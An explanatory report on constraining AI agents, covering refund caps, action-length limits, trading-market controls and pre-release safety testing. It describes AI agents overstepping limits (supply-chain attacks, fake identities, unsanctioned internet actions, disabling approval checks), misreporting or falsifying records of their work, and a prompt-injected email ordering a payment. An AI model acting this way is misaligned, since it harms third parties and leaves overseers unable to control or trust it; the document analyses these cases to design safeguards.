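1. A customer reports a cracked kettle that cost 65 euros and was ordered 12 days ago. The agent requests a refund to the original card. The request meets every rule, so the payment goes through and the daily total rises to 1,565 euros.
2. A customer reports that an 85-euro toaster and a 240-euro coffee machine both arrived broken. The agent plans two refunds to the original card. The program cuts the plan down, pays for the toaster and sends the coffee machine to a member of staff. The total is now 1,650 euros.
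3. An email about a scratched pan contains hidden text that tells the agent to send 180 euros to a new account. The agent obeys and requests the payment. The amount is below the limit and the total would be only 1,830 euros, but the account doesn't match the card on the order, so the program refuses.

The program stopped the third payment just by comparing an account with an order record, without detecting an attack. However, the second email exposes a loophole, because the agent could have refunded the coffee machine in two payments of 120 euros, each within the 200-euro limit. The shop has to apply the limit to the total refunded for each item.

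### Fifty refunds of 199 euros

Suppose the shop had set no daily total. Fifty members of a fraud ring each buy a 199-euro mixer, keep it and claim that it arrived broken. Each refund is below the 200-euro limit, goes to the right card and concerns a recent order, yet the shop loses 50 × 199 = 9,950 euros in one night. If the shop halved the limit, the fraudsters would just choose cheaper products and send more emails.

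The zone therefore has to cover sequences as well as single actions. If S is the amount the agent has already refunded that day, the program should allow a further refund of x euros only if

x ≤ 200 and S + x ≤ 2,000

With this rule, the first ten refunds go through, totaling 1,990 euros, and the program stops the eleventh. Terminal 3's payroll agent in Singapore had a similar ceiling on its total bank transfer, and pre-trade limits apply the same idea to orders on financial markets. Most of the caps that Bensalem and colleagues describe are for quantities such as speed and force, which a controller can measure at a given moment. A shop that used their scheme would have to add its own running total.

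The program also has to keep the day's refund total in one place. If two copies of the agent both see that the shop has refunded 1,900 euros and each pays out another 100, the total reaches 2,100. To prevent this, the program should reserve the money before paying it out. Haryanto says more generally that the system's records must update atomically, meaning all at once, so that no check relies on a half-finished change.

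A patient thief could still take 1,990 euros a day, or 59,700 euros over 30 days. The shop could add a monthly limit, or have someone check the refunds whenever the agent reaches the daily limit. Honest customers could reach that limit too. If a batch of kettles is faulty, refunds could use up the 2,000 euros by noon, and the remaining customers would have to wait for a member of staff. The wait would be annoying, but the shop can fix a late refund more easily than it can recover a stolen one.

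### Limits on how long an agent acts alone

*AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes letting an agent take at most T actions in a row before a human has to step in. The proposal addresses the risk of human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes. Regulators often judge a model's danger by the computing power used to train it, but many agents now gain their abilities from reasoning they do after training. Regulators also can't rely on watching for warning signs in the world at large, since nobody knows what all of them would be. The proposal therefore limits the agent's own actions, which are easier to observe.

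The limit rises with experience. Once there is enough evidence that every sequence of T − 1 actions carries very low risk, Osogami treats sequences of T actions as acceptable. For example, an agent with a long safe record on sequences of up to 1,000 actions may take 1,001. This reasoning assumes that one more action changes the risk only slightly, that the shorter sequence leaves the world in a safe state, and that no single action from such a state can cause a catastrophe. Osogami accepts that length is not a direct measure of risk, but argues that the number of dangerous sequences grows as sequences get longer.

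A developer seeking permission to deploy an agent would file a list of the actions the agent may take by itself, the maximum length of a sequence of actions, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. The developer would also explain how it counts actions. It might count only those that affect the outside world, such as payments and messages, and not each word the model produces while reasoning.

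A limit of ten payments per sequence would stop the fraud ring at 1,990 euros if all fifty refunds belonged to one sequence. But the shop may start the refund agent afresh for each email. The agent then carries out fifty separate sequences, each consisting of looking up an order, requesting a refund and sending a reply, and none comes near the limit. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but has no solution for agents that combine their efforts by chance. For money, a cap on the daily total works better because it applies however the actions are divided into sequences.

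A length limit is more useful when there is no obvious quantity to add up. The agent in the United Nations University example set out to find an old email and risked reinstalling the whole system. A limit of five actions would have brought in a person long before that.

Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the limit. It would be safer for an outside program to do both, because some agents falsified the transcripts of their own work during OpenAI's tests in July 2026.

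### Levels of autonomy and agency

A regulator might prefer a few standard levels to a separate limit for every agent. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) uses two five-level scales, one for autonomy and one for agency. Agency combines an agent's action space with the information it can see.

| Level | Autonomy: the person's role | Agency: what the agent can do |
|---|---|---|
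| 1 | Gives every command | Reason and write using the text supplied |
| 2 | Works back and forth with the agent | Use safe local tools |
| 3 | Confirms the direction of the agent's plan | Read outside sources |
| 4 | Approves important actions | Make changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Watches and can intervene | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

Safin and Balta argue that a more autonomous agent should have less agency, because a person can catch fewer of its mistakes. An agent that pays refunds without approval is at level 5 for both autonomy and agency. They consider this combination the most valuable and, for technical and legal reasons, the hardest to deploy.

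They offer six ways to move an agent to a safer or more useful position. One is to add or remove tools, and another is to hand part of the work to a second agent. The other four would all help the shop:

- Fencing a tool means building a limit into it, such as the 200-euro limit in the payment tool.
- Staging a change means making it provisional first. If refunds stay pending until six in the evening and staff can cancel them until then, the agent's agency drops from level 5 to level 4.
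- A checkpoint always stops the work at the same step for a person to review.
- An escalation stops the work only when the agent is unsure or the case is outside its remit.

The levels are too coarse to define a permitted zone. A 20-euro refund and a 20,000-euro refund are both payments, so both are at level 5, and the shop still has to set the limits on amounts. Safin and Balta also draw curves through combinations of autonomy and agency that they consider equally workable, but these curves are only sketches.

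Safin and Balta apply the scheme to a public body whose agent sorts incoming documents and emails each one to the right department. The design originally required an expert to approve every email. As the sorting became more accurate, the organisation dropped that requirement from the live system and had experts review only the documents the software classified with low confidence. Loosening a condition as the evidence improves is sensible, but Safin and Balta don't report the error rates, so readers can't judge whether the organisation did it too soon.

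Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, use the word "agency" for something else. They mean how rigidly a system sticks to its preferences, how readily it carries on without asking, and how persistently it pursues a goal. They propose to measure these traits inside the model, with small classifiers that read its internal activity, and to adjust them by changing that activity:

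h → h + αv

Here h is the model's internal state at a given layer, v is the direction associated with a trait such as persistence, and α sets how much to strengthen or weaken the trait. Boddy and Joseph expect this to be harder for a deceptive model to evade than a check on what it writes.

With such a measure, regulators could require tests against standard levels before release and set lower limits for sensitive fields and a ceiling for all agents. But Boddy and Joseph do not define the levels, and they have not yet tested the method on agents. Only a company with access to the model's internals could use it, which excludes businesses that rent a model over the internet. Their proposal is also more about restraining agents than defining which actions they are permitted to take. A lower setting for persistence might have kept one of the assistants that Vals AI tested from sending 187 messages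 about a train refund, but it would not have determined which of those messages the assistant was allowed to send.

### Tasks that resist listing

The refund agent has five tools, and its owner can describe every use of them. But nobody could list in advance everything an assistant might have to do to organise a family's move to Lisbon, such as write to landlords, compare schools, cancel contracts and order electricity.

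Osogami replies that if the range of possible actions is too open for a developer to ensure each one is safe, the agent is not ready for deployment. *Bounded AI might be viable*, by Mateusz, similarly argues that people can set reliable bounds on an AI system only in a field they understand well. This rules out work that is both dangerous and poorly understood, though a system might still handle parts of it that people can check. For instance, the assistant could search for flats and draft letters while the family signed the contracts. Haryanto's rule for unforeseen cases would also help, because it sends anything outside the mandate to a named person.

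These replies work for the move to Lisbon, though they cause many interruptions. They are less convincing for coding agents, which may have a single tool that runs any command. A list with that one entry permits almost everything a computer can do. OpenAI's agents had permission to install software packages, and they used the package store to reach the internet. Limits on such agents have to apply to the files and networks that a command can reach, which is a matter of containment. The objection therefore holds against lists of actions as a general method, but it does not affect narrow agents such as the shop's.

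### Messages with unlimited effects

An email counts as one action however much harm it does. Osogami includes writing a document among the actions that are acceptable individually, but also shows that AI can do serious harm merely by influencing people, with the example of a woman who lost 830,000 euros to a fraud built on AI-generated photographs and news articles. Osogami deals with dangerous single actions by leaving them out of the agent's action space. This is easy for a developer to do with a command to launch a missile but much harder with email, because the danger depends on the wording and the agent needs email to do its job.

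Mateusz would set separate bounds on an AI system's effects inside and outside its field of work, with stricter ones outside. He says it should be practically impossible for effects to spread between the two. But an email to a customer is meant to have an effect outside the shop. Safin and Balta classed the document-sorting agent's emails as easy to undo because recipients could correct mistakes. That is reasonable for a document sent to the wrong department, but a customer who reads that her cracked kettle is safe to use has no reason to suspect a mistake.

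This objection stands. Templates and limits on recipients make serious harm less likely, but they don't cap it as the daily total caps refunds.

### Mistaken readings of the situation

Any check relies on a description of the situation, which may be wrong. The operational layer in the three-layer scheme always gives the same verdict for the same estimate of the surroundings, so that auditors can reproduce its decisions. If the estimate is wrong, the layer will repeat the same mistake. Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge this and propose estimating beforehand the probability that conditions are outside the permitted domain, and using wider safety margins when that probability is high.

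That estimate can be poor when somebody tries to mislead the system. Bensalem and colleagues cite a test in which leading language models failed to detect 12.24 per cent of requests outside their remit, and 70.72 per cent when those requests were disguised. For their own figure of 0.90 for the operational layer, they assume a purpose-built checker and no attacker, but the refund agent's owner can't assume there will be no attacker.

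Haryanto offers a partial remedy, a system that keeps facts from official records apart from the model's own summaries and predictions, and blocks an action if the evidence for it has changed. For example, if the agent reads an order at 10:00 and a member of staff refunds it by phone at 10:02, the agent has to check again before it pays, which prevents a double refund. The system can't help when the evidence was false from the start, as when a customer sends a photograph of somebody else's broken kettle.

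The objection applies to that kind of fact, but not to the whole zone. The price, the card, the date of the order and the daily total come from the shop's own records, so a program can check them without understanding the email. To decide whether the kettle is broken, the agent has to rely on the customer's honesty and its own judgement, but even if it believed every false story, it would pay out no more than 2,000 euros a day.

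## Automated trading and limits the software cannot override

In stock markets, fast, autonomous software already acts on a system that everybody shares. Trading programs send orders within thousandths of a second, and a faulty program can harm both the firm that runs it and strangers who happen to be trading at the time. Regulators in the United States and the European Union therefore require limits between the program and the market, much as a shop might cap its daily refunds.

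### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update cost Knight Capital more than $460 million. Knight was a broker, a firm that trades on exchanges for its customers and for itself, and it accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. The problem came from code that the firm had stopped using in 2003, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

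The code, called Power Peg, was part of Knight's router, a program that split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Power Peg counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code. It left Power Peg on the servers and did not test whether it still worked. The failure then unfolded in five steps:

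1. From 27 July 2012, Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August. The new code reused the flag that had once activated Power Peg.
2. A technician missed one of the servers. Knight had no rule that a second technician should check the work, and nobody noticed.
3. On 1 August, about an hour and a half before the market opened, an internal system began emailing staff about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these emails before the opening. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
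4. When the market opened, seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag activated Power Peg, which no longer had a working counter and kept sending orders after it had bought or sold everything the customer wanted.
5. Staff looked for the fault while the router went on trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven healthy servers, which then began to run Power Peg too.

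In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its loss averaged roughly $10 million a minute. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10 per cent while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so some other investors got worse prices.

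Knight had controls at several points before an order reached the router, but they couldn't catch the router's own errors. No program compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but that limit was not connected to any system that could block an order. The main monitoring tool showed positions only after the trades had happened. It sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Senior staff saw the positions growing as soon as the market opened, but they had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. OpenAI's staff lacked a similar procedure when they investigated the alert of 27 June 2026.

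### The American rule on market access

A rule meant to prevent such losses, SEC Rule 15c3-5, had been in force since July 2011, with some parts taking effect that November. The SEC adopted it in 2010, partly because some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, without any checks. By one estimate, this "naked" access accounted for 38 per cent of US share trading. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* illustrates the danger with a faulty program that sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20. If the fault goes undetected for two minutes, the program can place 120,000 orders worth $720 million.

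Under the rule, an order has to pass the broker's checks before it reaches the market:

1. **Credit and capital.** The broker sets a credit limit for each customer and a capital limit for itself. Its system rejects any order that would take the running total over a limit.
2. **Errors.** The system rejects orders whose price or size is outside set bounds, either singly or over a short period. It also rejects orders that look like duplicates.
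3. **Legal restrictions.** The system blocks orders from people the broker has not authorised, and orders for securities that the customer is barred from trading.

The broker must have direct and exclusive control of these checks. It can use software from another company that is independent of the customer, but only the broker's staff may adjust the limits. The SEC reasoned that a customer who controlled the checks "would be policing itself". A broker can delegate some of the legal checks, but not the financial ones, to another registered broker that knows the end customer better. It remains responsible for all of them.

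The broker must review at least once a year whether its controls are effective. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

The SEC requires brokers to set their own limits through controls "reasonably designed" for their business, because a broker that serves households needs different limits from one that serves high-speed traders. Some firms wanted exchanges to run the checks instead. The SEC allowed exchanges to add their own but kept the main responsibility with brokers. Others objected that the checks would slow small trading firms so much that their strategies would stop working. The SEC accepted that some small firms might suffer but still applied the rule to them, as a minimum condition requires.

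### Why the rule did not prevent the loss

Knight had not put the required limits in place, so its loss does not show that they are useless. It built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of nearly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the account's $2 million limit would have stopped the router after about a second if it had been able to block orders, and even a $100 million limit would have stopped it within a minute.

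Knight had not discovered the gap because its compliance review did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Before the rule took effect, the compliance department listed the existing controls, confirmed that they worked as intended and concluded that the firm complied. In October 2011, a trading desk mistakenly used test data to quote prices and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed the system involved but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders.

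The chief executive's certificate did not reveal the problem either. In March 2012, he certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied. According to the SEC, this was a drafting error he had not noticed. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements, which showed only that they too believed the firm was compliant. An engineer could have learned more by sending an oversized order through a test copy of the router and checking whether anything blocked it.

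Knight's position also exposed a weakness in the rule. When a customer trades through a broker, the broker is a separate firm with its own money at risk, so it has good reason to enforce the limits. But Knight operated the router, set the limits and certified them, so it was policing itself, which the SEC had refused to let customers do.

The rule did not require an outsider to test Knight's controls before the firm connected new code to the market. The 2013 settlement, reached after the loss, required an independent consultant to review them, including whether the capital limits could block orders automatically. Knight also agreed to pay $12 million in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. If the risk of losing hundreds of millions of dollars had not led Knight to test its limits properly, the risk of a far smaller fine was unlikely to do so.

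### The European rules

In the European Union, the main requirements are in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). They go into more detail than the American rule about how a firm should introduce, run and stop its software:

- **Conformance testing:** before a firm deploys or materially updates an algorithm, it must test that the algorithm works correctly with the systems of the exchange or access provider. It must test for unintended behaviour in an environment separate from live trading.
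- **Controlled deployment:** the firm sets limits in advance on the number of securities, the price, value and number of orders, the size of positions and the number of exchanges. A person chosen by senior management has to authorise the launch.
- **Pre-trade limits:** the firm's system blocks orders with abnormal prices, values or volumes, and limits the number of messages. Orders count towards these limits as soon as the firm sends them.
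- **Automatic throttle:** after a set number of repeated executions, the system switches off until a designated member of staff switches it on again.
- **Kill function:** the firm must be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, on every exchange it uses.
- **Annual self-assessment:** the firm reviews its algorithms, controls and governance, and tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of the previous six months. Its internal auditors check the report and senior management approves it.

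Conformance testing might not have prevented Knight's losses, because the new code worked on every server that had it. The throttle would have been more useful, since Power Peg kept repeating the same action. The kill function would have done little by itself because it can't reverse completed trades. The European rules therefore also require arrangements for shutting down the algorithm and live monitoring that produces an alert within five seconds of an event.

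A firm that gives customers direct access to an exchange must run their orders through its own checks, even if the customers have checks too. Only the firm providing access may change the limits. But a firm that trades for itself largely assesses itself, as in the United States.

Years after these rules were written, supervisors still applied them unevenly. In a February 2026 briefing for national regulators, the European Securities and Markets Authority listed pre-trade controls among the areas where their practices had diverged (ESMA, 2026). The briefing drew on a joint review that followed a 2022 flash crash in Nordic stock markets, according to Linklaters' *MiFID II ESMA issues supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading*.

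### Circuit breakers and separate enforcement

An exchange can also protect itself without relying on the firms that trade there. A circuit breaker pauses trading in a stock when its price moves too far in a short time. American exchanges introduced breakers for single stocks in 2010, after a crash on 6 May in which the market fell by more than 5 per cent in minutes and then recovered. Mistaken orders set off the breakers for the Washington Post Company that June and for Progress Energy that September.

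In Europe, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires exchanges to have arrangements for managing volatility, suspending access and cancelling trades. A circuit breaker works even if nobody knows which firm caused the problem, but it reacts to a stock's price, not a firm's exposure. A firm that spreads its mistakes over 154 stocks, as Knight did, can therefore lose a large sum while many of the prices stay within their limits.

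Circuit breakers and brokers' limits are both designed to sit outside the algorithm, where someone other than its author can enforce them. This separation matters for people as well as software. An October 2026 opinion piece in Observer gives the example of Nick Leeson, a trader at the British bank Barings who also ran the office that recorded and settled his trades. He concealed losses of about £827 million until the bank collapsed in 1995. The article argues that an AI agent should likewise never be able to alter the only authoritative record of what it did.

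### Financial regulators on AI agents

In its annual report of December 2025, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers, warned that AI agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority users had given them. It also warned that complicated reasoning could make results hard to trace. But its advice on generative AI was mild. According to DLA Piper (2025), the report listed measures that firms "may want to consider".

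FINRA's later post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, added that agents may lack the predictability that traditional supervision assumes. Greg Ruppert, who wrote the post, invited firms to describe how they were approaching agents, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA flags rise of agentic AI, seeks member firms' feedback*.

The European briefing also covers AI. JD Supra's *ESMA supervisory briefing on algorithmic trading in the EU* explains that trading counts as algorithmic if software sets any parameter of an order, such as its price, even when people intervene. Software that only routes orders or processes completed trades is exempt. An investment firm whose AI agent set the prices of share orders would therefore seem to fall under the existing rules, even if an employee approved each order.

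According to Linklaters, ESMA also wants firms to guard against small changes that add up to a materially different, untested model. Knight's untested 2005 change shows how long such a problem can stay hidden. ESMA's briefing is not binding, according to CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*.

Neither regulator proposed a separate numerical limit for AI agents. They may not need one for trading, because a broker's system can reject an oversized order whether it came from a person, a conventional program or a language model. But these rules apply to securities trading and do not cover a shop's refunds.

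### What carries over to agents

A payment company could apply most of these controls to the refund agent. Besides enforcing the daily total, it could block the agent after a run of similar payments until a named employee re-enables it. These checks should come after the agent's last decision, since Knight's controls failed partly because they came before the router. The shop could start with ten refunds a day of at most 50 euros each and raise the limits as evidence accumulates. Before launch, it should request a refund just above the limit and confirm that the payment company refuses it.

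If the shop needs an exception to the limits, it can borrow from the European rules. These allow a firm to release a blocked order only for a specific trade and in exceptional circumstances, after its risk managers have checked it and a designated person has approved it.

A payment company may have less reason than a broker to enforce such limits. A broker is responsible for all trading under its identity and can lose its own capital, but a mistaken refund comes out of the shop's account. So the shop may have to ask for the cap in its contract.

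Limits on agents that make bookings can count places or appointments instead of money. A gym could limit how many places each member may hold, and it would not need to know whether a person or an agent made the booking.

A broker can add up orders in 154 stocks and compare the total with a limit because each order has a value in dollars. Other actions, such as sending an email or deleting a file, have no common unit to add up. A limit on the number of actions would not have stopped Amazon's Kiro, which deleted only one live environment. Exchanges can also cancel some clearly mistaken trades, as they did with trades in the chip company Rambus in January 2010, but nobody can cancel an email that has been sent.

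Many agents also have no single gateway that all their actions must pass through. An order can reach an American exchange only through a broker with access, and it carries that broker's identifier. But an agent with a browser and a company card can deal with thousands of websites, and a cap at one payment company doesn't limit what it spends through another. The owner can force all the agent's traffic through one controlled gateway, though the owner is then policing itself, as Knight was.

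Trading limits are also designed for software like Power Peg, which repeated a mistake very quickly but never tried to get around a limit. OpenAI's agents did try, so a limit on a capable agent has to withstand deliberate attack. The payment company should keep that limit on a system the agent cannot change.

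## Restraint as a condition of release

A payment company can cap the refunds an agent issues, but it can't set a similar limit on what the agent writes in an email or tries next in a web browser. Where such limits don't cover an agent's actions, safety depends on the agent's restraint. In September 2026, OpenAI held back a model partly because the model showed too little restraint.

### The model OpenAI withheld

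On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to put into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision to the Wall Street Journal, and most of what is publicly known comes from that interview.

*OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in OpenAI's internal tests, and in some of them did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that it sometimes relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. Jain said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and on how it told users about its work.

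These two faults are worse together than apart. Suppose the kitchen shop's refund agent refunds a 240-euro coffee machine when it should have referred the case to staff. If it reports the refund accurately, someone can deal with it that afternoon, but if it reports that it referred the case, nobody has a reason to check whether a refund was made.

OpenAI has not said publicly what the bar was. Jain told the Journal that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the report did not name them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*. The press accounts give no score or pass mark, and no outside body has confirmed the findings. The findings are still fairly credible because OpenAI gave up a product launch over them, but the company was under heavy criticism that month for what its agents had done to other organisations, so it also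 stood to benefit from caution.

OpenAI did release the next Astra model, GPT-6.2, and reported its safety tests in the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main findings. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. A similar problem was one of the faults that had kept OpenAI from releasing GPT-6.1 Astra seven weeks earlier. GPT-6.2 may well have done better than GPT-6.1 on the two unnamed evaluations, but because OpenAI never published the threshold, outsiders can't tell whether the model improved or the threshold changed.

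### Nineteen actions on the live internet

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published much more about its own tests, including one that went wrong. In July 2026 it was comparing two simulated networks that it uses to measure how well models can attack computers, and it ran seven models on them a total of 122 times. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In the most serious case, an agent used false identities to try to get malicious code accepted into a public software project, but the project's maintainer rejected it. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though it said that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

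Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent, and later agents found and used accounts and material that an earlier one had left behind. Mythos 5's nine runs were therefore not independent, and 21 per cent is not a reliable estimate of how often it does this, even in tests of this kind.

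AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task appear unsolvable within the agent's scope. That mistake doesn't fully explain the agents' behavior, because they sometimes behaved the same way when they had everything they needed.

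AISI had deliberately given the agents the connection they used, but had not foreseen what they would use it for. None of them tried to break out of the sandbox. In the terms used for the refund agent, they stayed inside their action space but left their permitted-action zone, and only restraint could have stopped them. AISI now requires a specific justification for internet access in its tests and is adding monitoring that can block an agent while it works. A second testing organisation reported similar incidents on the same day, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

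### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

AISI then built a simulation to measure this behaviour safely, and used it on GPT-6 Astra before the model's public release. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A model wrote 100 scenarios, each a difficult hacking exercise with a stated target. In most of them, earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. Other AI models simulated the internet and the people on it, so the agent could not reach anything real. The agent went through each scenario five times, with up to 200 turns each time.

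Souly and colleagues counted how often an agent carried out a full supply-chain attack, meaning it tried to plant harmful code in software that other people install. GPT-6 Astra did so in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, but it faced a smaller set of scenarios. Five runs of 100 scenarios would make 500 runs for each of the other two models, but the researchers do not state the exact number used to calculate the percentages.

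The figures may be too low for these scenarios, because some runs ended before the agent had got past an early obstacle. They are very weak evidence of how often an ordinary deployed agent would misbehave. AISI wrote the scenarios to provoke the behaviour and switched off the classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of it. A refund agent, for example, has no hacking task, and customer complaints seldom leave it without good options.

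GPT-6 Astra also often suspected that its surroundings were simulated, and sometimes gave this as a reason for attacking. An agent that believes nobody can be hurt may act differently when people are at risk. But the suspicion does not fully excuse the attacks, because in some runs the model attacked a target it had earlier described as probably real. It also claimed to see faults in the simulation that were not there, and once dismissed a 64-character code as fake, claiming it had only 63 characters.

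OpenAI's tests ranked the two models in the opposite order. Its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* concludes that Astra broke safety and security rules less readily than Sol across the company's alignment tests as a whole. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in one of OpenAI's simulations, monitors raised 34 serious flags for Astra over 54,218 tasks, compared with 73 for Sol. Astra's 34 flags included a case where it read people's messages with a credential it had extracted and one where it turned off the requirement that each action be approved.

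Both results can be right: Astra overstepped about half as often as Sol in a large sample of working tasks, but more than four times as often in a small set of situations designed to provoke overstepping. A developer that published only one result would mislead its customers about how the model behaves in the other setting. Most customers will give the model mundane tasks, so the LessWrong post *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* goes too far in objecting to any conclusion about alignment drawn from tests on such tasks. OpenAI's figure of 34 serious flags in 54,218 tasks is more relevant to those customers, and it isn't negligible. At that rate, a company that gave the agent 10,000 similar tasks a month would see about six serious flags.

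### Red lines that no user can waive

Making restraint a condition of release requires specifying what the agent must not do. One approach is a short list of actions that are forbidden whatever the user asks for. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, written by researchers including Stuart Russell, set out this idea in March 2025. It distinguishes forbidden uses, which restrict what people do with AI, from forbidden behaviours, which restrict the AI system itself. For example, an agent must not spy on someone through a webcam, even if that would help with a legitimate request.

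Their examples are that an AI system must not:

- copy itself without authorisation from a person
- break into computer systems
- help anyone develop weapons of mass destruction
- physically attack people
- pose as a human
- defame real people
- carry out unauthorised surveillance
- pass on private information without authorisation
- discriminate

They do not propose to make all nine of these into law. In their view, a good red line is clearly defined, forbids something almost everyone finds unacceptable, and applies everywhere. Several of the nine don't meet this standard, because countries define defamation and discrimination differently, and whether chemistry advice helps someone build a weapon depends on what that person already knows.

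The agents that attacked Hugging Face violated the rule against breaking into computers, and the AISI agent that invented supporters for its code violated the rule against posing as a human. Even the rule on computers, which looks like one of the clearest, depends on authorisation. Companies pay security testers to break into their systems, and AISI had asked its agents to break into a simulated one. To obey the rule, an agent has to work out which systems it has permission to attack, and GPT-6 Astra sometimes got this wrong or ignored its own conclusion.

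The Forum's contributors want developers to provide high-confidence guarantees of compliance with red lines before deployment, as the nuclear and aviation industries do, possibly through licensing or a safety case. They also want red lines backed by safeguards in the system that prevent a breach if the argument for its safety turns out to be wrong.

In September 2025, the Global Call for AI Red Lines asked governments to have an international agreement on such limits operating by the end of 2026. That deadline is now weeks away, and governments will almost certainly miss it. In October 2026, the scientists behind the open letter were still asking for an international body, and the White House accord of September is voluntary. Some national laws forbid particular uses of AI, but these bans are aimed at people and do not require a developer to show how its agent behaves when left alone.

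Red lines also cover only the gravest acts. None of the nine would stop a refund agent from refunding the wrong coffee machine or telling a customer that a cracked kettle is safe. To avoid those mistakes, the agent depends on the shop's instructions.

### Limits that nobody wrote down

A shop cannot write instructions for every situation. A new employee asked to settle a complaint knows without being told not to threaten the customer, promise her a job or call her at midnight. An agent has to infer such limits too. In July, AISI had not told its agents to stay off other people's systems. OpenAI also noted in its account of the incident that the agents had no explicit rules on how they could use the internet. AISI explained that such instructions had not previously seemed necessary with models trained to behave well.

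Explicit instructions help a great deal. Souly and colleagues took the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had most often gone out of scope in early testing and added one sentence to the instructions: "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope." Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs (52 per cent) to 4 of 49 (8 per cent). The shop can add a sentence like this at no cost. However, 8 per cent is still a high rate for something the agent had been clearly told not to do, even in scenarios chosen for its worst behaviour.

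An agent that is unsure of a limit can ask. In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked the operator for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while the two older models never asked. With nobody there to answer, the software sent a standard reply telling the agent to proceed and use its best judgement, as test software commonly does. In 44 per cent of runs the agent took this as approval, sometimes after remarking that the reply was probably automatic. Asking is therefore a safeguard only if a person answers, and IMDA's rule of refusing by default should cover automatic messages as well as silence. A shop can test this by leaving a request unanswered overnight and checking in the morning that the agent has not acted.

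Asking too often causes problems too. OpenAI had been trying to fix what it calls "model laziness", in which a model stops before finishing the job. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved in this respect, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Jain said it was still difficult to keep an agent within its permitted scope while letting it push through obstacles. Both problems come from how the agent responds when it is blocked. An expired password may be a fault to work around or a sign that someone has withdrawn the agent's access, and the agent may be unable to tell which from within the task.

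Making an agent more cautious can create a lot of extra work for staff, as some invented figures show. Suppose the refund agent receives 1,000 emails, of which 20 call for something outside its authority. It stops and asks staff about 18 of those 20 (90 per cent) and oversteps on the other two. It also asks needlessly about 49 of the other 980 (5 per cent). If the developer makes the agent more cautious, so that it catches 19 of the 20 but also asks about 196 of the ordinary emails (20 per cent), staff receive 147 more needless requests and the agent makes one fewer mistake. That many requests also make alert fatigue more likely.

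A test of restraint has to count the times an agent stops needlessly as well as the times it oversteps, because an agent that refused every task would be useless but still get a perfect score on AISI's simulation.

### The case against relying on restraint

Many security specialists would not count a model's restraint as protection. The NCSC tells organisations not to rely on a model's built-in safety features, and AISI concluded from its own incident that good containment should not depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

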